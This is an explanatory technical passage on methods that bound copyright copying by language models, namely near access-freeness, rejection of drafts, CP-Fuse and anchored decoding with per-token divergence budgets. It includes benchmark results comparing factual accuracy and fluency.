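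Vyas and colleagues call a model k-near access-free if, for every protected work, its output distribution diverges by at most k bits from that of a model trained without the work. They measure the divergence in two ways. The worst-case divergence depends only on the output whose probability increases most. If it is at most k, the model is at most 2^k times as likely to copy the work as the model trained without it. The average-case divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can be at most k even if some outputs become more than 2^k times as likely.

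To build such a model, Vyas and colleagues split the training data in two so that each protected work appears in only one half. They train a model on each half and combine the two models' probabilities for each complete output. Taking the minimum of the two probabilities gives a worst-case divergence of at most log₂(1/Z), where Z is the sum of these minimums over all outputs. Taking the square root of their product gives an average-case divergence of at most 2 log₂(1/Z), where Z is the sum of the square roots.

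Suppose one model reproduces a certain novel half of the time, another reproduces a different novel half of the time, and both assign the same probability to every other output. Each novel has zero probability under one of the models, so the combination never reproduces either. The normaliser is one half because the only probability lost is the half that each model assigned to its novel.

A second method rejects finished drafts. An ordinary model trained on all the data writes a draft, and the system computes the ratio of the draft's probability under this model to its probability under each of the two models trained on half the data. It accepts the draft only if the logarithm of each ratio is at most a threshold k. If it accepts a fraction v of drafts, the accepted output is near access-free in the worst case, with a bound of k + log₂(1/v) bits. A threshold that accepts half of the drafts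 therefore adds one bit to k.

The same test can turn a soft veto into a hard one. In the two-step example, the base model is 99 times as likely to write the harmful output as the guard is, a difference of 6.6 bits. A threshold of 1 bit rejects every harmful draft and accepts every safe one.

Long texts make it harder to set the threshold because small differences between the models add up. If the base model gives each token a probability only 10 percent higher than the guard does, the difference over 200 tokens is 27 bits. Copying is still easy to detect at that length, since 200 tokens copied from a novel amount to 400 bits if the base model has memorized the passage and the guard gives each token a probability of one quarter. But if the base model omits a security check 90 percent of the time and the guard omits it 1 percent of the time, the omission contributes only 6.5 bits, which is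 easily lost among ordinary differences in style.

The same contrast affects the risk bound. The guard in this illustration reproduces the 200-token passage with a probability of about 1 in 10¹²⁰. Even with an overlap of 7 in 10 billion, the geometric-mean bound keeps the probability of copying below 1 in 10⁵⁰. The guarantee can therefore remain useful for long copied passages when the overlap is tiny, but drawing a sample by rejection may be impractical.

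### What near access-freeness leaves out

The definition compares one model with another, so it allows whatever the second model would do. If a user pastes a poem into the prompt and asks for a copy, a model that never saw the poem in training will also copy it. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable, since nobody blames a word processor for text that its user pastes in. The method also requires that no protected work appear in both halves of the data, which is hard to ensure for a novel that thousands of web pages quote.

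*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy the definition and still enable verbatim copying. The guarantee applies to each prompt separately, so it does not cover a user who assembles a text from the responses to many prompts. A single prompt can also lead to copying, even if it contains only ideas from the work, which copyright does not protect.

### Spending a budget across tokens

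Combining complete outputs takes a lot of computation, so later methods work token by token while trying to limit the whole text. CP-Fuse, which Abad and colleagues introduced in 2024, combines two models trained on separate data. At each step, it mixes their next-token distributions, using weights that depend on the probability each model assigns to the text so far. If the text is becoming much more likely under one model, that model may be reproducing its training data, so CP-Fuse gives the other more weight.

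*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) sets an explicit limit for the complete output. It combines a "risky" model trained on mixed data with a "safe" one trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each step, it uses a token-level product whose exponents sum to one, and gives the risky model as much weight as possible while keeping the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the safe model's next-token distribution within that step's budget.

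The chain rule for this divergence turns the step limits into a limit on the complete output. The divergence between two distributions over whole texts equals the sum of the step-by-step divergences, averaged over texts drawn from the first distribution. If that sum is at most K for every text, the divergence over complete outputs is also at most K. This holds even if the combination doesn't match the sequence-level product, because the guarantee only concerns the combination's divergence from the safe model.

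Unused budget carries over. With an allowance of 1 per token, a system that uses 0.1 on each of the first ten tokens has 10 available for the eleventh. If the prompt is suspicious, the system starts with a negative budget. To set its size, He et al. take the log ratio of each prompt token's probability under the risky model to its probability under the safe model, and average the five largest. If the average is 3, the system uses only the safe model for the first three tokens. They found that copying tends to begin early in a response, when this restriction applies.

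The running budget resembles the safety state in InferenceGuard, but it tracks divergence instead of estimated harm, so it needs no harm classifier.

The guarantee limits only an average, so it is much weaker against rare events than a worst-case limit. The safe model reproduces the 200-token passage with a probability of 1 in 2⁴⁰⁰, or about e⁻²⁷⁷. A worst-case limit of 20 nats in total would allow copying with a probability of at most e²⁰ × e⁻²⁷⁷, which is practically zero. An average-case limit of 20 nats allows the system to recite the passage about 7 percent of the time, because the other responses can stay close to the safe model and bring the average down. At 1.5 nats per token, the total limit is 300 nats, which allows the system to recite the passage every time.

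He and colleagues also derived a worst-case version. It produced more fluent text for the same reduction in copying, but less accurate facts.

Their main tests used passages from 16 copyrighted novels as prompts and measured overlap between the continuations and the originals in six ways. They looked for settings that removed at least 75 percent of the difference in copying between the risky model and the safe one. The table shows the best results at that level with Llama 3.1 70B as the risky model and the 1.8-billion-parameter TinyComma as the safe one. Factual accuracy is the share of correct claims in generated biographies, and a language model rated fluency out of 5. TokenSwap replaces the large model's probabilities for common words with the small model's.

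| Method | Factual accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Safe model alone | 0.09 | 3.0 |
| CP-Fuse | 0.20 | 3.21 |
| TokenSwap | 0.44 | 3.77 |
| Anchored decoding | 0.53 | 4.02 |

Anchored decoding slowed generation by a factor of only about 1.1, because the safe model is much smaller. A byte-level version, which does not require the two models to share a vocabulary, also gave the best trade-off for five other pairs of models. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CP-Fuse, which assumes two models of similar quality and here had to treat a weak model as equal to a stronger one.

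The reduction in copying was measured in experiments, and the budget alone does not guarantee it. The responses were at most 200 tokens long, roughly 150 words, so the tests did not cover copying over several pages. He and colleagues add that the guarantee is meaningful only if the safe model's training data is free of protected text, and that it does not establish that an output is legal.
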